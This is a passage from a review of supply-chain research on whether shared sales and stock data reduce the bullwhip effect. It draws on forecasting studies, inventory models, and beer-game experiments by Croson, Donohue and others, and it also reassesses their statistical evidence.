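Using sales data reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts by between 7.1% and 81.1%, with a median reduction of 53%. The reduction was statistically significant for 12 of the 14 products, but not for the one with the 7.1% reduction. Safety stock is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast error, not its square, so a 53% reduction in mean squared error would let the manufacturer hold about a third less safety stock. Across all products, the average percentage error fell from 56% to 33%.

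Theory had predicted a much smaller benefit from sharing sales data. Cui and colleagues checked the estimated ordering rules and found that, if the retailer had followed them strictly, a supplier could have worked out demand from orders alone for 10 of the 14 products, so sales data should have added nothing for those 10.

Interviews with the planners suggested why they were not. Planners round an order up to fill a truck, or order extra on a Friday to be safe over the weekend. The supplier sees the quantity but not the reason, which affects the next order. Suppose the retailer closes half of any gap between its target and actual stock each week, and one week orders 100 cases more than usual. If the planner was filling a truck, the retailer now has 100 cases too many and will order 50 fewer than usual next week. If customers bought the extra 100 cases, there is no surplus to correct. A supplier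 with sales data can tell the two situations apart, while one with only the orders has to forecast something in between. Cui and colleagues prove that these "decision deviations" give sales data a positive value whatever pattern demand follows.

Their forecasts support this explanation. Forecasts that put sales data through the ordering rule but ignored the deviations were worse than forecasts from orders alone. Knowing how the retailer places orders was about as valuable as having its sales figures. However, the deviations are whatever the estimated rule fails to explain, and they account for 57% to 93% of the combined variance of deviations and demand shocks. Some of that variance may come from error in the estimated rule, or from daily decisions that weekly data blur, rather than from private knowledge. Sales data would improve the forecasts in any of these cases.

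Raghunathan's inference therefore works for a retailer that orders by formula, but much less well for one whose planners use their judgement. Even prompt sales data have limits, because a retailer cannot give a supplier more warning than it has itself. Bray and Mendelson measured the bullwhip at thousands of American companies in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*. According to Cui and colleagues, they traced a significant part of the amplification to last-minute shocks.

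### From better forecasts to lower costs

A better forecast saves money only if firms then hold less stock or run short less often. Cachon and Fisher (2000), in *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information*, calculated the savings from sharing information for a supplier that serves several identical retailers. Demand is random, with a constant average that everyone knows. Each retailer orders in fixed batches when its stock falls to a set level. The supplier always sees these orders. If the retailers share information, it also sees their stock at all times, and uses this to decide when to restock and which retailer should get scarce goods first.

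Across 768 examples, sharing information reduced the chain's total cost by 2.2% on average and by 12% at most. Cutting delivery times nearly in half saved 21% on average, and halving the batch size saved 22%. Cachon and Fisher concluded that firms in such chains would gain much more from using information technology to move goods faster and in smaller batches than from exchanging more data.

The supplier was using the data well. Chen notes that the cost of Cachon and Fisher's policy came close to the lower limit they calculated for any policy with full information. The saving is small partly because, in this model, the supplier already knows average demand and can infer from an order that the retailer's stock has just fallen to the reorder level. A press release from INFORMS (2000), the society that publishes *Management Science*, limits the result to products such as groceries, and says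 that sharing could still be very valuable for fashion, toys and other short-lived goods with unpredictable demand.

Other models with stable demand give similar figures. In Chen's own study of 1,536 examples of a chain with one firm at each stage, centralised demand information cut costs by 1.75% on average and by at most 9%. Chen also reviews a 1998 model by Aviv and Federgruen in which each firm minimises its own costs. There, sharing demand information saved about 2% on average, and most of the saving went to the supplier. Letting the supplier decide when and how much to ship, on terms that gave it reason to minimise the whole chain's costs, saved a further 4.7%.

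Gavirneni, Kapuscinski and Tayur reported much larger savings in 1999, but only for the supplier. In their model, as Chen describes it, the supplier can produce only a limited amount each period, and the retailer waits until its stock is low before ordering enough to refill it. Suppose the retailer fills up to 100 units, reorders once it has fewer than 20, and sells about 10 a week. The supplier then gets an order for 80 or 90 units roughly every eight or nine weeks. If it can make only 20 units a week, it has to start producing several weeks before the order arrives.

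The baseline supplier sees only the retailer's orders, treats each week's order as an independent random draw, and always keeps the same target. Telling it the retailer's ordering rule and the distribution of demand reduced its costs by 10% to 90%, because it could then use the time since the last order to estimate when the next was likely. Adding live data on the retailer's unit sales since that order reduced the remaining costs by another 1% to 35%. Most of the larger savings therefore came from knowing how the retailer orders, which doesn't require a continuous feed of data. Those savings were also large partly because the baseline supplier was naive, since it might have noticed without being told that a large order is seldom followed immediately by another.

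Live sales data were worth little when demand was highly variable, or when the retailer's orders were very small or very large. Findings on capacity differ. In Gavirneni and colleagues' model, the savings from knowing the retailer's ordering rule rose with the supplier's capacity, presumably because a supplier with spare capacity can wait until an order is close, while one without it has to produce most weeks whatever it knows. Aviv and Federgruen found that sharing was worth more when capacity was tight. In their model, retailers wait for late goods, whereas Gavirneni and colleagues' retailer buys whatever is missing elsewhere.

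## Do people order more steadily when they can see demand or each other's stock?

In theory, a supply chain has no bullwhip effect if everyone in it knows the distribution of demand, whether or not they share data. Croson and Donohue tested this in April 2002 on 88 business students at the University of Minnesota. The students still amplified orders. Those who could see one another's stock ordered somewhat more steadily, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

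### A chart of everyone's stock

The students played the computerised beer game in teams of four, with 11 teams in each of two conditions. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each whole number equally likely. The experimenters explained this to everyone and left it written on the board. The game ran for 48 weeks, but players weren't told when it would end, so they had no reason to run down their stock towards the finish. In one condition, players saw only their own stock and backlog. In the other, a bar chart on every screen showed the stock or backlog of all four players and updated each week.

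Each team has three links between neighbouring stages, so there are 33 per condition. Order variance rose from one stage to the next at 27 links (82%) without the chart and at 23 (69%) with it. Chance alone would give about half. The table shows the average order variance at each stage and the resulting amplification ratio.

| Stage | Variance, no chart | Variance, with chart | Ratio, no chart | Ratio, with chart |
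|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Distributor | 39 | 23.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The retailers' ratios compare their orders with customers' purchases, which were the same for every team. Katok and Hyndman's *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* lists these purchases week by week, and their variance is about 6.9. The figure of 39 for distributors is calculated from the ratios in Croson and Donohue's text, but their table gives 47.83, so the chart cut distributors' variance by either 41% or 52%.

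Even the retailers' orders varied more than customers' purchases, although the retailers saw every purchase and knew how likely each level of demand was. The particular run of purchases may have led them to do this. From week 12 to week 21, customers happened to buy only 1.3 cases a week on average, and then they bought 7 and 8 in the next two weeks. A retailer who mistook the lull for a lasting change would have cut its orders just before it needed the stock.

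Nearly all the improvement came from the distributors, who amplified variation in orders much less when they could see the chart. The factory's orders also became 37% steadier, but its own amplification ratio did not fall, so it apparently benefited from receiving steadier orders.

Croson and Donohue suggest that players upstream used the chart to anticipate their customers' orders. If the wholesaler's stock drops from 12 cases to 2, the distributor can see that a large order is probably coming and prepare for it. When the wholesaler orders 20 cases, the distributor can also see that it is restocking, so there is no reason to expect another order for 20 the week after. The chart doesn't help a retailer in this way, because its customers are the public and it already knows how they behave.

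The chart could also have helped the retailer by showing when the wholesaler was out of stock. This would explain a late delivery and give the retailer less reason to order the same beer twice. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management* (2002), an earlier survey by Croson and Donohue, had proposed shared stock and sales data as a possible remedy for supply-line underweighting. Their experiment did not support this idea. Without the chart, an extra case in stock reduced the next order by 0.24 cases on average, and an extra case on its way reduced it by 0.03. With the chart, the reductions were 0.19 and 0.03. Under an order-up-to policy, both would be 1. All 44 players underweighted the supply line without the chart, and 42 of 44 did with it.

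Experienced people make the same mistake. Croson and Donohue also ran the game without the chart for 20 members of a logistics managers' association, many of whom already knew the game. They discarded the team that did worst because its distributor and factory had colluded. Among the 16 remaining players, variance rose at 75% of the links, and the ratios were between 1.1 and 1.6, lower than the students'. But 15 of the 16 underweighted the supply line, and an extra case on its way reduced their orders by only 0.02 of a case. The managers never played with the chart, so nobody knows whether they would have used it better than the students did.

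### How strong is the evidence?

The average variance across all players fell from 32.59 without the chart to 21.67 with it. Croson and Donohue report a two-tailed p-value of 0.028 for this difference, but 0.028 is actually the one-tailed value, the probability of a fall at least this large if the chart had no effect. The two-tailed value, which also counts equally large rises, is 0.055, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is defensible because they predicted a fall, but calling it two-tailed makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

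The test also treats the 44 players in each condition as independent, even though a wholesaler who orders erratically makes the distributor's and factory's orders less steady too. The number of independent observations is closer to 11, the number of teams, than to 44.

The evidence on amplification is weaker still. Croson and Donohue report the drop from 82% to 69% as significant (p = 0.034), but the drop is four links out of 33, and an ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.25. They also compared the amplification ratios and found no significant difference across all links (p = 0.32). When they tested each link separately, they counted only the drop between wholesaler and distributor as significant, and its test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11.

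Croson and Donohue paid the teams according to cost but published results only for orders, so their experiment doesn't show whether the chart saved any money.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

*A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) repeated ten prominent experiments, chosen with advice from other researchers in the field. One compared ordering with and without the stock chart. Katok and Hyndman ran it at the University of Texas at Dallas, and a second team ran it at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Both teams used the original test, which compares the ranks of players' order variances, so a few players with extreme variances cannot dominate the result.

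| Sample | Players | Median variance, no chart | Median variance, with chart | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2002 | 88 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 0.055 |
| Texas | 260 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
| Wisconsin | 224 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication because the result was significant in Wisconsin but not in Texas. They had aimed for 254 students at each site, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

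The medians don't show how extreme some of the ordering was. In Texas, the average order variance without the chart was 8,434, which is about the variance of a player who orders 4 cases every week for 48 weeks, except for a single order of 640. Averages are nearly useless in such data. In Wisconsin, the average variance was four times higher with the chart than without it, while the median was a third lower. Katok and Hyndman tried several ways of removing the outliers, and none changed the conclusion at either site.

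Croson and Donohue (2022), in their *Response to Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, suggest that the sites' results may differ because of where people played. Everyone in Minnesota and Wisconsin played in a classroom, while some of the Texas students played from home during the pandemic. People in the same room can see that the others have heard the instructions and are paying attention, which may make them trust the others to order sensibly. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the Texas sessions also differed in other ways, since they were spread over two years. The difference between the two results could also easily be chance, and both point the same way as the original.

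Croson and Donohue also wonder whether students have changed. Most now learn about supply chains in class, and they lived through the pandemic shortages. But knowing about the bullwhip effect should make orders steadier, and the typical player without the chart ordered more erratically at both new sites than in Minnesota twenty years earlier.

Together, the two replications make a real effect on order variance more likely than the original study did alone. Weighting the two sites equally gives a combined p-value of about 0.02, although this again treats teammates as independent. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the median fell by 14% in Texas and 36% in Wisconsin. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reruns both conditions with language models as the players.

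### Whose stock is worth seeing?

The chart in the 2002 experiment showed every player the whole chain. Croson and Donohue (2005), in *Upstream versus downstream information and its impact on the bullwhip effect*, tested upstream and downstream information separately to find out which mattered. Their 96 MBA students played the same game, with the same known demand and a bonus that again depended on the team's result. In seven teams, players saw only their own stock. In nine teams, they also saw the stock of every stage upstream of them, so the retailer saw the whole chain and the factory saw nothing new. In the other eight, they also saw the stock of every stage downstream, so the factory saw the whole chain and the retailer saw nothing new.

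| Stage | Own stock only | Suppliers' stock shown | Customers' stock shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.2 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Wholesaler | 43.4 | 59.3 | 21.4 |
| Distributor | 87.4 | 56.2 | 32.3 |
| Factory | 181.7 | 93.4 | 57.3 |
| Average | 80.7 | 55.1 | 30.1 |

When players could see their customers' stock, the average variance of orders was 63% lower than the baseline at the distributor and 68% lower at the factory. Seeing suppliers' stock doesn't seem to have helped the retailers and wholesalers, who had the most new information. Their orders varied more than in the baseline, though not significantly.

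Croson and Donohue conclude that downstream information steadies orders and upstream information doesn't. The pattern fits their explanation of the earlier experiment, but the statistics support it less firmly than they report. They give a p-value of 0.044 for the comparison between sharing customers' stock and no sharing, across all players. Their test statistic implies 0.089 one-sided and 0.18 two-sided, so they seem to have halved the two-sided value twice instead of once. The result for distributors and factories alone is better supported, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.055.

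The experiments also had too few teams, seven or eight per condition, to measure the effect of information precisely, because results varied widely between groups even when they had the same information. When players could see suppliers' stock, the variance of the factory's orders was about half the baseline, although the factory players had exactly the same information as in the baseline. Steadier orders from distributors may explain some of that difference, and luck may explain the rest. Without sharing, order variance averaged 80.7 among the MBA students, against 32.6 among the undergraduates who had played almost the same game 18 months earlier. The MBA students who could see their customers' stock ordered about as steadily as undergraduates who could see nobody's.

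Order variance rose across 90% of links in the baseline, 67% when people could see their suppliers' stock, and 83% when they could see their customers' stock. The share fell more with suppliers' stock, which had seemed useless, than with customers' stock, which had seemed useful. This happened because wholesalers who could see their suppliers' stock ordered so erratically that the distributors behind them were less likely to order even more erratically. The share of links that amplify variance can therefore fall even when orders become more variable overall.

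After the game, some retailers and wholesalers said they were frustrated at watching their suppliers make poor decisions they couldn't change. They could see when a supplier had run out, but they didn't want to order less because this would leave them short too. Some factory players could see too much beer piling up downstream and felt equally powerless. One asked for the right to decide how much to send to the other stages, an arrangement known as vendor-managed inventory.

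In one study, firms that let their supplier manage their stock did better than firms that only shared data. *A literature review on operational decisions applied to collaborative supply chains* (2020) describes this study, by Dong and colleagues, of one manufacturer and 30 distributors, all of whom shared information. Twenty of the distributors also let the manufacturer manage their stock. For the items it managed, stock was 7% lower on average, and items ran out 31% less often. The companies may have chosen the arrangement because it suited them, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

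### Showing players what customers buy

Croson and Donohue also tested shared sales data, in a 2003 experiment where all players again knew that demand was uniform between 0 and 8. *New Perspectives on the Bullwhip Effect* (Çoban, 2010), a master's thesis with a survey of beer-game experiments, reports that sharing reduced the variance of orders, especially at the distributor and the factory. Sharing also significantly reduced amplification, which the stock chart had not clearly done, but the bullwhip effect persisted.

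These players already knew the average demand, but a weekly sales figure can still show the factory player that an order for 30 cases did not come from a rush of customers. The players could have worked this out from the rules, since customers never bought more than 8 cases a week, but a current figure on the screen may be harder to overlook than a sentence on the board. Stock data can serve the same purpose because, as Croson and Donohue point out, anyone who can see the retailer's stock from week to week can work out what customers bought.

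The results are less encouraging when players don't know how demand behaves. In *Supply Chain Decision Making*, Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004) ran a beer game and varied the length of the delays, whether players saw final sales, and the shape of demand over time. According to Çoban, they used a single step up, an S-shaped rise, and an S-shaped rise with random error. Sharing sales data helped only with the step, and could make the chain less efficient when demand was S-shaped.

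Steckel and colleagues attribute the harm to distraction. When demand keeps changing, each week's new sales figures draw upstream players' attention away from the orders coming in from the next stage and the goods already in the supply line, both of which matter more to them. A distributor has to fill the wholesaler's orders, whatever customers are buying. If sales are 8 cases and the wholesaler orders 20, a distributor who planned for 8 ends up with a backlog.

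Seeing the sales figures helps players much more when demand changes in a single step, as in the standard game. Sales are constant after the step, so every player can tell that the waves of orders are coming from inside the chain.

An S-shaped rise in demand could also mislead managers who extrapolate from recent sales. Suppose weekly sales go 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12 and then stay at 12. A factory manager who sees sales rise from 7 to 9 might expect them to reach 17 four weeks later and brew enough beer for that, but sales would be only 12 when the beer was ready. A manager who couldn't see sales couldn't make this mistake, but might well make a larger one by responding to amplified orders. Distraction and extrapolation would both make shared sales data less useful when demand keeps changing, so this result alone is not enough to distinguish them.

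The results of the 2003 and 2004 experiments are consistent. Players who know that demand is stable can treat each sales figure as noise around a known average and use it mainly to judge the orders they receive. Players who don't know this have to decide whether each new figure signals a trend, and they may decide wrongly. The difference matters for companies because their planners rarely know the distribution of demand. The 2020 review found 73 articles on information exchange, of which only 17 studied behaviour. It found none that rigorously examined how shared data affect forecasts that planners adjust by judgement.

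### Why shorter delays are a safer remedy

Shortening the delays improved efficiency in Steckel and colleagues' experiment, but how much depended on the shape of demand. They describe faster cycles as beneficial and shared sales data as only sometimes beneficial. Cachon and Fisher had similarly ranked faster cycles above shared data for firms that order by rule.

Shorter delays also help human players by reducing the surplus they build up when they ignore orders already on the way. Suppose a player is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra. With a four-week delay, the shortage remains for the next three weeks, and the player orders another 10 each week. By the time the first 10 arrive, the player has ordered 40 extra cases and will end up with 30 too many. With a two-week delay, the same player orders 20 extra and ends up with 10 too many. Halving the delay cuts the surplus by two-thirds, even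 though the player still ignores orders on the way.

Sales data, by contrast, help only if the player notices them, interprets them correctly and orders differently as a result. A player who ignores the supply line can know exactly what customers bought this week and still order the same 10 cases four times.

Experiments on information sharing have measured cost less often than order variance. Çoban cites one that measured cost, a web-based game by Machuca and Barajas (2004), in which electronic data interchange between the stages reduced both the bullwhip effect and average inventory costs. This kind of link can speed up communication as well as give players more data, so the savings may not have come from players being better informed.

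### Anticipating a neighbour, or correcting one's own rule

Shared data could steady orders by helping players predict what their neighbours will do, or by improving their own ordering rule. The experiments give some support to the first explanation. In both of Croson and Donohue's experiments on stock, the gains were concentrated at the distributor and the factory, and in the second they were largest when these players could see their customers' stock. A distributor can use the wholesaler's stock to predict the wholesaler's orders, while a retailer who sees that stock mostly learns about shortages it can't fix.

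This evidence is indirect, because Croson and Donohue did not test whether a player's orders responded to a neighbour's stock. Their regressions, which leave out neighbours' stock, explained 68% of the variation in orders without the chart and 56% with it. This fall is consistent with players having begun to react to something else on the screen. But it was largest among retailers, whose orders hardly became steadier, so it provides little evidence about prediction upstream.

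The evidence that shared data correct the ordering rule is much weaker. Croson and Donohue print regression results for every player, so we can compare the 11 distributors in each condition, the group that improved most. On average, an extra case of beer in the supply line reduced a distributor's next order by 0.09 cases without the chart and increased it by 0.03 with the chart. Distributors with the chart ordered more steadily without paying any more attention to beer on its way.

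Distributors with the chart did react less strongly to surpluses and shortages in their own stock. An extra case on the shelf reduced their next order by 0.14 cases, compared with 0.24 without the chart. Like the smoothing rules discussed earlier, weaker reactions steady orders even if a player predicts nothing. With so few players the difference could be chance, and it was not significant across all 44 players in each condition. If it is real, the chart may have steadied orders partly by making players react less to their stock.

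Players can still amplify variation in orders even when customers buy a constant, announced amount, so not knowing demand cannot be the only cause. Changing who decides the orders may help more than sharing more data. In Çoban's experiment, two people ran each stage and had to agree on a single order. One was judged on the cost of stock and the other on the cost of backlog, so each had a reason to resist extreme orders proposed by the other. Çoban found that this conflict can reduce the bullwhip effect without any new information passing between the stages, though part of the benefit may come from having two people think about each order.

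## Why do orders still swing when everyone knows demand?

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues ran a beer game in which customers bought exactly 4 cases a week and every player knew it. Even without batching, rationing or price changes, orders still swung wildly, producing the bullwhip effect. The players were uncertain only about what their partners would do.

### A game with nothing to forecast

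The experiments took place in spring 2003 with 160 students at a public university in the north-eastern United States, 40 in each of four versions of the game. The experimenters announced that customers would buy 4 cases every week and kept the figure on every screen during play. They also quizzed the students on this before play, and everyone answered correctly. As in Croson and Donohue's earlier experiments, each student's bonus depended on the team's total cost.

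In three of the four versions, players began with no stock, no backlog and 4 cases at each step of the pipeline. If everyone ordered 4 cases a week, 4 would arrive and 4 would leave, and the team would pay nothing.

A small departure from this is surprisingly expensive. Suppose the retailer wants a little spare beer and orders 8 cases in the first week, then goes back to 4. Nobody else in the chain has any to spare. Even if the other players only pass on the orders they receive, the extra order takes six weeks to reach the factory, and the beer takes three weeks to brew and another six to travel down the chain. The retailer waits 15 weeks for the extra 4 cases, instead of the usual four weeks. Meanwhile the wholesaler owes 4 cases for 11 weeks, the distributor for seven and the factory for three, which costs the team $84. If the retailer loses patience and orders the beer again, all of this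 gets worse.

### Coordination risk and common knowledge

Coordination risk arises when a player cannot be sure which decision rules the others will follow. Croson and colleagues trace it to two sources. Players may not have common knowledge of the right rule, and even if they do, they may doubt that their partners will carry it out. The doubt is about competence, since teammates share the same goal.

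A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If an experimenter hands each of the four players a sealed note explaining the best way to order, all four know the rule, but it isn't common knowledge. The wholesaler doesn't know what the retailer's note contains, and may still build up stock in case the retailer orders 20 cases. If the experimenter reads the note aloud to the group instead, the wholesaler knows that the retailer has heard it too, and that the retailer knows the wholesaler has heard it.

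Customer demand was common knowledge in all four experiments. The right ordering rule was common knowledge in only two of them.

### Four versions of the game

The table gives the standard deviation of orders, which is the square root of the variance used so far, so halving it cuts the variance by three-quarters. Customers' purchases do not vary here, so calculating an amplification ratio for the retailer would mean dividing by zero. Croson and colleagues instead counted the links between neighbouring stages where the standard deviation rose. They also excluded teams with extreme orders.

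| Experiment | Teams analysed | Median standard deviation of orders | Links where it rises | Median cost | Median share of supply line counted (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 of 10 | 15.7 | 79% | $9,151 | 0.08 |
| Right rule announced | 10 of 10 | 5.4 | 83% | $3,396 | 0.10 |
| Three partners automated | 35 of 40 | 1.7 | – | $47 | 0.14 |
| 12 cases of starting stock | 7 of 10 | 3.8 | 62% | $1,890 | 0.24 |

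In the baseline, no team kept its orders close to the 4 cases a week that customers bought. Factories ordered an average of 19 cases a week, so over 48 weeks the average factory ordered about 720 cases more than customers bought. Factories' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases. Afterwards, several players said they had realised that ordering 4 was cheapest but had not expected their teammates to understand this or act on it. One distributor ordered 10 cases as "an ample buffer in case a large order came in". One factory player complained of orders that went from 6 to 200 and back to 4.

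In the second experiment, the experimenters announced the best rule before play, which was to order just enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to 16 cases, or 12 for the factory. The standard deviation of orders fell by about two-thirds, so the variance fell by nearly 90%, and the median cost fell by 63%. Orders still became more variable upstream at 83% of links, but the increase seems to have been less steep. The median standard deviation was four times the retailers' in the baseline (15.7 against 3.9) and about twice the retailers' once everyone had heard the rule (5.4 against 2.5).

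In the third experiment, each of the 40 students played with three computer programs instead of human partners, and knew that the programs followed the announced rule. Ten students took each role. All of them received steady orders for 4 cases from the stage below, so the fair comparison is with the retailers in the first two experiments, who also faced steady orders. The students' standard deviation of 1.7 was significantly lower than the 3.9 of the baseline retailers, but not significantly lower than the 2.5 of retailers who had heard the rule and played with human partners. The median cost was $47, against $336 and $122 for those two groups of retailers. Although all 40 students knew the demand, the best rule and exactly how their partners would behave, only nine ordered exactly 4 cases every week.

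### Stock as a buffer against one's partners

The fourth experiment repeated the baseline, with no announced rule, except that every player started with 12 cases of beer in stock. The median cost fell from $9,151 to $1,890, although in theory this stock only adds cost. A team that ordered 4 cases a week and never drew on it would pay $1,152 over the game to store it, while a perfect team in the baseline would pay nothing.

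Croson and colleagues call this extra beer coordination stock. It protects a player from teammates' mistakes, whereas ordinary safety stock protects against random changes in demand or deliveries. It makes the mistakes less costly, though no easier to predict. If the retailer orders 4 extra cases and the wholesaler has 12 on the shelf, the beer arrives in four weeks instead of 15 and nobody runs up a backlog. The retailer also has less reason to order extra because it already has a buffer.

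Players with the buffer may also have reacted more calmly. They ordered about 26% of any gap between their desired and actual stock each week, compared with 47% in the baseline, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Croson and colleagues compare them to drivers who leave a large gap to the car ahead, so that when it slows they can ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard.

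The extra stock did not protect every team. Croson and colleagues excluded three of the ten teams in this experiment as extreme, but excluded none from the experiment in which they announced the rule. With every team included, the average standard deviation was 57.8 with the extra stock and 8.3 with the announced rule. The evidence that extra stock lowers costs is also weaker with every team included, as the gap between $2,840 and the baseline's $13,105 has a p-value of 0.09. Extra stock steadied the typical team's orders at least as well as announcing the rule did, but the announcement may do more to prevent extreme swings. Ten teams per experiment are too few to be sure.

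The result also depends on the relative costs of shortages and storage. In this game, a case owed costs twice as much as a case in stock. Where storage costs more than shortages, as it can for perishable or custom-made goods, a large buffer may cost more than the swings it prevents. The experiment also did not look for the best buffer size. Twelve cases is the traditional starting stock in the beer game, so players of the standard version have always had this protection.

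### Hoarding with no rivals

Some of the largest orders came from players who reacted to late deliveries by ordering far more than they needed. Inflating an order can help a customer when a product is rationed, but it can never help in this kind of game, which Sterman and Dogan (2015) also studied in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*. Each supplier has only one customer and the factory has unlimited capacity, so every case ordered eventually arrives.

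Even so, 20% of the players showed significant hoarding (raising their target for stock on the shelf when supply falters) and phantom ordering (placing extra orders to make up for slow deliveries). Sterman's *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* gives a cruder measure from the same research: 22% of players placed orders more than 25 times customer demand, or over 100 cases in a week.

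*When Less Leads to More*, an earlier paper by Dogan and Sterman, explains how late deliveries can lead to even longer delays. A player who needs 4 cases a week and expects to wait four weeks for delivery should have 16 cases on order. If the supplier runs out and the wait seems to have grown to eight weeks, the player should have 32 on order, and so orders 16 extra. This adds to the supplier's backlog and lengthens the wait, which seems to justify another increase. In the worst team of the baseline experiment, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases a week, but the wholesaler once ordered 30,000. Sterman's original ordering rule, which uses fixed targets, explains less than 5% of the variation in that wholesaler's orders, while a rule that lets the targets rise with demand and delivery times explains about 70%.

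A more flexible rule nearly always fits better, especially for players whose orders the old rule fitted badly, so a better fit alone proves little. Dogan and Sterman ran a sharper test on 11 such players, all retailers, wholesalers or distributors. They kept the new rule but held the expected delivery time at four weeks. The fit became significantly worse, so late deliveries seem to have mattered for these players. For most of the 240 players in their data, letting expected delivery times vary made little difference.

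Sterman and Dogan speculate that stress triggers an urge to hoard that evolved when food was scarce. The experiment did not measure stress, so this remains a guess. The bonus may also explain the most extreme orders. It could not fall below zero, so a player whose team was already too far behind to recover had nothing to lose by ordering 30,000 cases.

The cause matters for anyone deciding what to tell buyers during a shortage. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, discusses the petrol queues after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, where one driver waited in a half-mile line with a tank three-quarters full. Purchase limits should shorten such queues if drivers are calculating their chances of getting petrol, but may lengthen them if drivers are panicking, because the limits confirm that there is a shortage.

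### How much does distrust explain?

Players' own accounts support the idea that distrust made orders swing. So does a mathematical proof by Su (2008), cited by Croson and colleagues, that coordination risk can produce a bullwhip among imperfectly rational players even when orders and goods move without delay. But the players gave their accounts after the game, when blaming teammates was an easy excuse, and their orders support the idea less well than their accounts do.

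Distrust of partners probably doesn't explain most of the over-ordering at the start, because players departed from 4 cases almost as often when their partners were programs. In the baseline, 72% did so before anything unusual had happened to their orders, deliveries or stock, and most of them ordered too much. The share was 69% with automated partners and 75% after the rule was announced. The average excess among these players was larger after the announcement, at 6.3 cases against 2.6. Some of them may have misapplied the rule. A player who heard "bring the total up to 16" and forgot the 12 cases already on the way would have ordered 16 in the first week instead of 4.

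Forgetting the supply line is also the error that barely changed. The median player counted 8% of it in the baseline and 14% with automated partners, a difference that could easily be chance. With automated partners, the estimated weight was significantly below 100% for 96% of players. People make the same error in inventory tasks they perform alone, where they have nobody to distrust. Croson and colleagues had expected that players who no longer needed to guess at their teammates' behaviour would have more attention for the supply line, but they found no sign of this.

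Orders seem to keep swinging because people have trouble thinking about delays and accumulation. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* describes a pencil-and-paper exercise in which a factory's orders rise, production can respond only after a delay, and stock falls in the meantime. To rebuild the stock, the factory has to produce more than it sells for a while. Although they had all the data they needed, only 44% of 225 graduate students at MIT's business school drew production rising above orders at any point.

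Players did react less strongly to shortages. The median player ordered 47% of any gap each week in the baseline, 28% after the announcement and 24% with automated partners, though again neither fall was statistically significant. Players who forget the supply line re-order for the same shortage each week, so ordering a smaller part of it limits the damage. Croson and colleagues simulated a team of four median baseline players and found that lowering this fraction from 47% to 28% cut costs by 19%. The actual fall in median cost was 63%, so calmer reactions by typical players probably account for only part of it. The simulated factory's orders first peaked at 16 cases, while orders from factories in the experiment peaked at 215 on average, which suggests that much of the cost came from players who were far from typical.

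The design also leaves it unclear whether players ordered more steadily because their beliefs about their partners changed. Announcing the rule taught it to every player and also told them that the others had learned it. A group that received the rule privately would have helped separate these effects, but there was none. Automating the partners likewise changed both what players believed and what they experienced. A retailer with three competent suppliers gets steadier deliveries, and would probably order more steadily even without knowing why. One way to isolate the effect of trust would be to give two groups the same automated partners and tell only one group about them.

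### Knowing the stock and knowing the rule

A feed of sales data would not have helped these players, since it would have shown 4 every week. Players also need to know how their partners will respond to demand, stock and goods in transit, and they cannot work this out from data on those quantities alone. Suppose a distributor can see that the wholesaler is 10 cases short and has another 10 on the way. The distributor still cannot tell whether the wholesaler will count the supply line when ordering. A wholesaler who counts it will order the usual 4, while one who ignores it might order 14 to close the whole gap or 9 to close half of it.

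Displaying everyone's stock steadied orders only modestly in Croson and Donohue's earlier experiment, perhaps partly because players still could not reliably predict their partners' orders. A player can learn a partner's habits by watching the chart for long enough, but those habits may change if a late delivery alarms the partner.

Publishing an ordering rule helped, but the rule predicts a partner's orders only if the partner follows it. In 82% of the estimates for players who had heard the rule, the supply line got significantly less weight than the rule required, so a player who distrusted such teammates was often right. Automated partners were guaranteed to follow the rule, which an announcement could not ensure with human partners.

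## Does full information make self-interested agents efficient?

The beer-game players described so far earned more when their team's total cost fell, so they had no reason to save money at a partner's expense. Separate firms often have one. *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts* (Cachon, 2003) reviews models in which every firm has enough information to work out the best plan for the whole chain and could carry out its part, but has no incentive to do so.

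### Two firms with nothing hidden

In *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain*, Cachon and Zipkin (1999) studied a supplier that serves one retailer. Customer demand is random but follows a stable pattern, and deliveries take a fixed time. Both firms know the demand pattern and each other's costs. Each follows an order-up-to policy and chooses its target once, at the same time as the other, to minimise its own average cost. Each firm pays to store its stock and may also lose money when a customer has to wait. A shortage in the shop can, for example, damage the supplier's brand.

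Cachon and Zipkin predict what the firms will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, here a pair of targets at which neither firm could lower its own cost by changing only its own target. There is nearly always exactly one such pair, and it differs from the pair that minimises the chain's total cost.

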